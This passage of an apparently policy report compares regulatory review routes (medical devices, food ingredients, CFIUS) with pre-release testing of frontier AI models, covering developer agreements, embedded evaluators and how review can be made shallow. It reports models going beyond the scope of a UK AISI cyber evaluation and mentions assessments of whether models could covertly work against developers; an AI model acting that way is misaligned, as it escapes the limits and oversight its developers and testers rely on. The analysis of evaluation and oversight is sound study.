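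Full approval doesn't cause recalls either. It covers products such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators, whose faults are more dangerous. To measure the effect of the review route, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different reviews, and allow for faults that companies never detect or report.

The recall of DePuy's ASR artificial hip shows how review by comparison can go wrong. The hip reached the American market by comparison with earlier hips, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after surgeons around the world had implanted about 93,000. Each new device may differ only slightly from the one it is compared with, but after several such comparisons, the newest can have little in common with any device that was thoroughly tested. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" AI models carries a smaller risk of this kind, because its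 rules on reference models make long chains of comparison harder.

Medical devices also offer some evidence about safe harbours. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not block lawsuits under state law, and in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many of them. Companies still overwhelmingly use 510(k), the lighter route. For many of them, the cost of trials and delay must exceed the value of the legal protection, although regulators would not normally expect a company to seek premarket approval for a moderate-risk device anyway.

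### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, checks whether foreign investments threaten national security. For most deals the default is no filing, but some require one, including certain investments in critical technology. The committee can open a review on its own initiative, even after a deal has closed, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

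The parties can file a notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days and sometimes an investigation of up to 45 more. Since 2018 they have also been able to file a declaration, a shorter form that the committee must answer within 30 days. This option has been open to nearly all deals since 2020. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself, or say that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration. In the last case, the parties may file a notice or go ahead without clearance.

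| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Notice requested | Share leading to a request | Notices filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 25% | 229 |
| 2019 | 94 | 35 | 26 | 28% | 231 |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 | 28 | 22% | 187 |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 | 30 | 18% | 272 |
| 2022 | 154 | 90 | 50 | 32% | 286 |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 20 | 18% | 233 |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 17 | 15% | 209 |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 36 | 26% | 207 |

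The counts come from CFIUS's annual report to Congress. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) highlights the shift toward declarations in 2025 and the fall in the share cleared from 78% to 66%.

Notices made up 60% of the 347 filings in 2025, but a smaller share of deals began with a notice, because some deals were counted more than once. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, 37 within the year, and a deal that moved from a declaration to a notice also appears twice. Without the repeats, perhaps half of the deals began with a declaration, the short form. At least 51 of the 140 declarations were for deals that legally required a filing, so the number of declarations partly reflects legal requirements as well as willingness to volunteer.

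The report gives no breakdown by company size. The fee for a notice rises with the value of the deal, up to $300,000, while declarations are free. The fee is tiny compared with the value of a large deal, so time probably matters more.

#### Why risky deals skip the short form

Suppose that a deal would clear in a 45-day review. If the parties begin with a declaration, they wait 30 days and then, with probability q, need a notice and another 45 days. Counting only these official periods, the declaration saves time on average if

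30 + 45q < 45

so q must be below one third. In 2025 the committee requested a notice or could not reach a conclusion for 47 of 140 declarations, or 34%. For an average deal the two routes were therefore about equally fast. A deal with no obvious problem does better with a declaration, and one that is sure to need a notice wastes a month by filing the short form first.

Investors seem to follow this logic. From 2023 to 2025, Japanese investors filed 45 declarations and 62 notices, whereas Chinese investors, who can expect closer scrutiny, filed 9 declarations and 92 notices. Repeat filings probably inflate the Chinese total, but the difference is too large for them to explain fully.

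An AI regime could use the same arrangement. One worry about putting a price on leaving review, discussed earlier, is that developers would choose the lighter route for the most dangerous models. That is less likely if the reviewer can send any model on to full review and the time already spent does not count toward it. The arrangement depends on an official making that decision and on developers having some idea of how risky their own models are.

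#### Safe harbour and the search for missing deals

When the committee clears a deal, the parties get a safe harbour. The government will not normally review the deal again unless someone misled it or seriously broke an agreement made to reduce the risk. A buyer that never files could still be forced to sell what it bought.

The committee also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Many of these cases may have been harmless or outside its powers, so the figures are a poor guide to how many parties should have filed but didn't. But they show that a buyer with a sensitive deal cannot count on going unnoticed.

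Lapses in government funding caused the worst delays, suspending active cases for more than 120 days in total. They also suspended the deadlines, so deals were not cleared by default while officials were away from work. An AI law that clears models when a deadline passes would need a rule for shutdowns, because otherwise a month without funding could clear every model under review.

The Treasury has also begun a pilot scheme that collects information from selected foreign investors before they have a deal to file. An AI reviewer could copy this by studying a developer's security and testing methods in advance, and then spend the time before release on the model itself.

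### What keeps firms in the fuller route

| Industry | Lighter choice | Fuller choice | Use of the fuller choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food ingredients | Company's own conclusion, with no notice | GRAS notice to the FDA | About 40% of substances, or 30% to 57% across the FDA's range |
| Engineered crops | Sale without consultation | FDA consultation | Nearly all, by the FDA's account |
| Medical devices | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval | 2% of submissions, 2003–2007 |
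| Foreign investment | Declaration | Notice | 60% of filings in 2025, including repeats |

The fuller routes demand very different amounts of work, so the percentages don't measure how responsible each industry is. A crop developer submits evidence it has mostly gathered already, while a device company may need to run a trial for years. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two industries' percentages.

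Buyers' demands seem strongest for crops, because one doubtful variety can spoil everyone's grain. AI customers don't have that problem, since a bank can buy a reviewed model without caring what its competitors use. The closest equivalent to a grain trader is a cloud company that sells several developers' models and could refuse to carry any that had skipped review. But some cloud companies build models themselves or have invested in developers whose models they might have to refuse.

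Legal certainty best explains why firms file with CFIUS when no law requires it. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the CAISI agreements offer AI developers similar certainty. A narrow safe harbour like the one suggested earlier for lawsuits could also cover suspensions. Promising more would be unwise because people keep discovering new abilities in a model after release, whereas much of what matters about a deal is known when it closes.

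Fear of later action encourages firms to choose review only if the regulator is likely to find out when they don't. Mondaq's *Generally Recognized As Safe* (2026) lists the consequences if the FDA decides that an ingredient on sale is not GRAS, including lawsuits and forced withdrawal. Companies still do not notify the agency of most ingredients, probably because an ingredient can stay in food for years without attracting attention. A frontier model on public sale is much easier to notice, but a model kept inside the company is more like an unnotified ingredient, since a reviewer may not know it exists until something goes wrong.

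Device makers that go through full approval mostly do so because they have no alternative. This also helps explain why crop developers consult the FDA, since those that skip it may still have to face two other agencies. An American AI developer that declines testing usually faces no other reviewer before release, though it has duties in Europe if it sells there.

Crops are the best match for AI because they have only a few large developers. Those developers deal with the same officials repeatedly, and outsiders can keep track of nearly every important product. The FDA estimates that about 1,700 firms produce GRAS substances, which is far too many for that kind of relationship.

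Crops differ from AI most in how quickly they are developed. A year-long consultation may hardly delay a crop that takes a decade to develop, whereas AI developers release new models within months. Foreign investment reviews are closer to AI's timescale, with decisions in 30 to 90 days, and parties accept the wait partly because a forced sale would be much worse. Unlike many AI developers, most of these parties are also not racing a competitor. AI review would probably have to add almost no delay to attract as much participation as crop consultations do.

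## What frontier developers have done, and how to check whether review is real

Frontier AI developers are few enough that outsiders can usually find out which company has an agreement with which tester. They know much less about how each model was tested, because a developer that announces an agreement doesn't have to disclose how long each test took or what the testers could see.

### Seven developers

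| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | UK AISI and named models | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 | Signed in 2025 |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but not Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Signed in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 | Google signed in 2025 |
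| Microsoft | May 2026 | No named model confirmed | Signed in 2025 |
| xAI | May 2026 | No named model confirmed | Signed one chapter in 2025 |
| Meta | None announced | No named model confirmed | Refused in July 2025 |
| Moonshot (China) | None announced | Assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI | No signature announced |

The entries on UK AISI are incomplete because the institute does not name every model it tests. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon but did not list the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

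Meta is the only company in the table that publicly refused the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act, and it may have objected to parts of the Code unrelated to outside testing. It signed the White House accord, under which a company hires its own auditor and no release depends on a test. Those two decisions suggest Meta prefers oversight on terms it can set, though a general dislike of European regulation would also explain them.

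xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to other parts of the Code, including its copyright rules. For pre-deployment review this makes little difference, because that chapter contains the duty to arrange outside evaluation.

The assessment of Kimi K3 does not show that Moonshot is willing to undergo review, because the testers could examine the published weights without its consent. Other Chinese developers have come closer to endorsing review. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. However, the writing group states that the report does not represent any institution's position.

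US federal review may exclude open-weight models. White House officials told leading AI companies that the government planned to review only closed models, according to people familiar with the meeting, quoted in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. If that is still the plan, a developer can avoid federal review of a model by publishing its weights.

### Who tested which model

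The clearest public account of a tester's access in 2026 concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested it and reported that its access included the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

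The table below covers later releases. Its entries come from press reports and testers, so the developers' system cards may fill some of the gaps.

| Model | Outside tester before release | Length of test | Access | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | American organisations, but not UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | UK AISI | Not stated | Safeguards off in the Zero Energy test | Yes, including Zero Energy in December |
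| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | UK AISI, before wider release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI, timing not stated | Not stated | Safeguards off in the Zero Energy test | Yes, in December |

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the early test of GPT-6 Astra in a letter to a parliamentary committee. It is less clear whether the institute tested Gemini 4 Argon before any users had it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes the institute's work as coming before the technology's wider release, so selected users may already have had the model.

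No row gives a number of days, but older releases suggest that the number can be small. Apollo Research, a laboratory that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave testers of its o3 model early checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during development, as well as launch candidates. Early checkpoints let testers start sooner, but they have to repeat some work if the model then changes.

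Zero Energy, the simulated company network that both Astra models broke into, shows how quickly a test can go out of date. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute treats the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

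Testing can also cause incidents. On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation, which began on 25 July and took place on simulated networks. A reviewer that asks for a model without safeguards needs a secure environment to run it in, and a developer can reasonably ask for proof that the environment is secure before handing the model over.

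### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to explain publicly how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. About three weeks later, it published the first model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits. Critics complained that the card contained little about safety.

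In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise, as Time magazine reported. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The reply doesn't show whether they tested the model before or after its March release.

The word "experimental" was part of the problem because Google treated full documentation as due only after that stage, while critics pointed out that the public was already using the model. A regime could avoid such arguments by starting the duty when anyone outside the company first gets access, whatever the developer calls the release, though it would then need the narrow exception for named testers suggested earlier.

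### Washington's request about British testing

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model because the companies are American, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

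A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic also declined to comment. But when it launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The British government replied that UK AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

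ITPro reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to launch without UK AISI taking part in its early tests. De Zoete said Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Yet the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. If the policy covered every new model, American testers may have finished with Astra in time. Officials may also have made the request only after British testing of Astra had begun, or treated the two companies differently.

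The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request by 11 October. Narayan said the next day that Britain had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep its access. He also told The Indian Express that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

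The missing test of Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence about Anthropic's own commitment, because the company seems to have followed its government's wishes. A public record of reviews would therefore need to show whether a test took place and, if not, who decided against it.

Requiring one government to finish its review before another begins also makes the second review much more expensive. Suppose American tests take 30 days and British tests take 15. The British tests add nothing to the wait if both start together, but they add 15 days if they start after the American tests end, which would cost the large developer in the earlier example $300 million. A company that would accept parallel testing might then refuse the second reviewer.

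### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to host embedded evaluators. These are outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised that month that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

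Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR does not need permission to publish. Anthropic can require it to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

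Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The number of evaluators a company works with is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone has examined it.

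OpenAI started a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

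| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Tools broadly comparable to those of internal risk teams | Some internal resources, including source code and training data, according to the needs of each assessment |
| Staff | Free to talk, outside listed categories | Apollo speaks mainly to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Grounds for withholding information | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | For Apollo, technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
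| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | OpenAI's principles call for time to fix findings first |

Critics said OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower in scope than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

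OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He still concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI tied it to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge.

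OpenAI offers significant technical access, including to source code, which few outsiders ever see. But an assessor can't learn from source code that an engineer raised a concern last month and her manager dismissed it. Assessors learn such things by talking to people, often people who were not on any interview list.

Time limits matter even when a company cooperates. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reported.

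### Comparing conduct with promises

OpenAI's conduct has partly matched its June blueprint, which called for compulsory CAISI evaluations with published findings. The company gave GPT-6 Astra to outside testers before release and later opened some of its internal systems. But its staff had to approve METR's June post.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also set out principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible when attackers could exploit a flaw at once, but without a fixed limit it could keep an unwelcome result from the public until long after the model's release.

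Anthropic has asked for stronger government powers than OpenAI has, and it gave METR more freedom than OpenAI gave its assessors. Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, but that doesn't contradict its position if the US government asked it to wait. Meta has made fewer promises about outside testing, so there is less to compare its conduct against.

Many of the developers' written promises are too vague to check. For example, a company that says it "may consider" pausing keeps its promise whether or not it pauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote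 down, so a developer could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

### How deep a test can go

Charnock and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's access to the model from the time it has and the information it receives about the model. They define three levels of access.

At the lowest level, AL1, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, but learns little about how the developer built or tested it. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 adds substantial information about the model and a partial view of its internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They think this might suit a model with a significant jump in capability. At AL3, the evaluator can see everything inside the model, retrain it and read comprehensive documentation. They recommend this for the largest advances,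 or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result.

The authors believe their levels match the EU Code's three standards for judging access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

Shallow access to a model tends to give testers false reassurance. Access to a version without safeguards and to the model's chain of thought helps testers tell a refusal from an inability. Retraining the model goes further because it can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

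Lack of time has a similar effect. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who has time for 50 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes (0.98⁵⁰). With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.2%. An attacker who can try thousands of times will find the ability whether or not the evaluator did.

Testing agents takes longer still. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. To test an agent, an evaluator must first give it tools and a realistic environment to work in. If setup takes three days of a week's access, only four remain for the test.

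Deeper access creates security risks for the developer and takes up staff time. An evaluator could leak information about safeguards, or work out a model's size and design from its internals. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods common in other industries, such as secure reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. Their proposals would still take up the time of the staff who know the model best, just before a launch.

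A company can therefore reduce almost every burden of review without withdrawing from it. It could cut testers' time from four weeks to four days, give them an early checkpoint instead of the final model, or limit whom they can interview. It would still appear on the list of participants and could still tell customers that outsiders had tested its models. Formally withdrawing would attract attention, so making the review shallower is usually easier. Sometimes this happens unintentionally, as when a launch is moved two weeks earlier and the testers lose that time.

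### What a regulator could publish

A regulator could make this visible with five measures, none of which would reveal the result of a test.

- **Share of covered releases reviewed before release.** The regulator should count releases, not companies, and treat the first access by outside users as the release.
- **Share by route.** Full review, lighter routes and release without review each need a separate figure. A combined figure would hide a move from full review to something easier.
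- **Days of access.** The count should start when testers have a working version of the model and end when they must report. The median and the shortest period are more useful than the average, which a few long reviews can pull up.
- **Depth of access.** For each model, the regulator could give the level of access, whether testers had a version without safeguards, and whether they tested the version that the developer released.
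- **Releases cleared by lapse of time.** Each entry should name the model and explain why the reviewer missed its deadline.

Because there are only a few developers, a list of models would be more informative than percentages. It could come out a month after each release, when the launch date is no longer secret. Developers might object that a short review of a minor update would look bad on the list, but the regulator could address this by labeling updates.

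The regulator also needs a complete list of releases, or it will calculate every share from the wrong total. Developers could file a short notice whenever a new version reached their own staff or selected partners, and face a penalty if they failed to report one.

### A year of full enrolment

Suppose Calder, Marlow, Tarn and Finch, the invented developers from earlier examples, all enrol in a regime where full review lasts up to 30 days. They make 20 covered releases in a year.

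| Developer | Releases | Full review completed | Lighter route | Cleared by lapse of time | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Marlow | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tarn | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finch | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Only half of the 20 releases went through full review. The regulator can still truthfully announce that every developer has enrolled and that outsiders completed some kind of review before 16 of the releases, or 80%.

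The length of the ten full reviews also varied. Testers had access for 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 20, 22, 25 and 30 days. The median was 5.5 days, and the four longest reviews raised the average to 12.4. In the six shortest, testers could only send questions and read answers. Only four of the 20 releases had at least 20 days of testing in which testers could examine the model's internals.

Even these figures give every release equal weight. Suppose the Calder model cleared because time ran out was Heron 2, its most capable system, and two of Calder's three full reviews covered small translation models. Calder's record would then be much worse than it looks in the table, and readers could see this only from a list of named models.

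Each gap has a different remedy. The three lapses call for more testers or a longer deadline. Calder released one model without review by calling it a research preview, so the regulator needs a tighter definition of release. The regulator should also check a sample of the comparisons that qualified the six models for the lighter route. To prevent short reviews, it may need to set a minimum number of days, which would make developers wait longer unless testing started earlier.

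### What the record cannot show

Few developers have faced a clear choice between full review and a lighter route. In the United States, a developer mostly decides whether to accept testing at all, and may not make even that decision freely. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages, soon after a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models.

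The government later began deciding which organisations could join the early-access programmes of both companies. The White House calls participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disputed this when speaking to CNBC, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A developer that cooperates under these conditions may value the review or may just want to stay on good terms with the government.

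Refusals are also hard to detect, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that quietly declined a federal test from one that was never asked. In Europe, the public may not learn that a provider has used the exemption for "similarly safe" models.

The embedded-evaluator pledges are the closest example of developers freely choosing how deeply to be scrutinised, since no law required either company to make one. By December, Anthropic had kept its promise more fully than OpenAI had. But two companies are too few to show how rich developers behave, and both programmes were less than two months old. OpenAI had also just dealt with a serious security failure, which gave it an ordinary reason to be careful about whom it let into its systems. Neither company is publicly known to have postponed a launch because its embedded evaluators needed more time.
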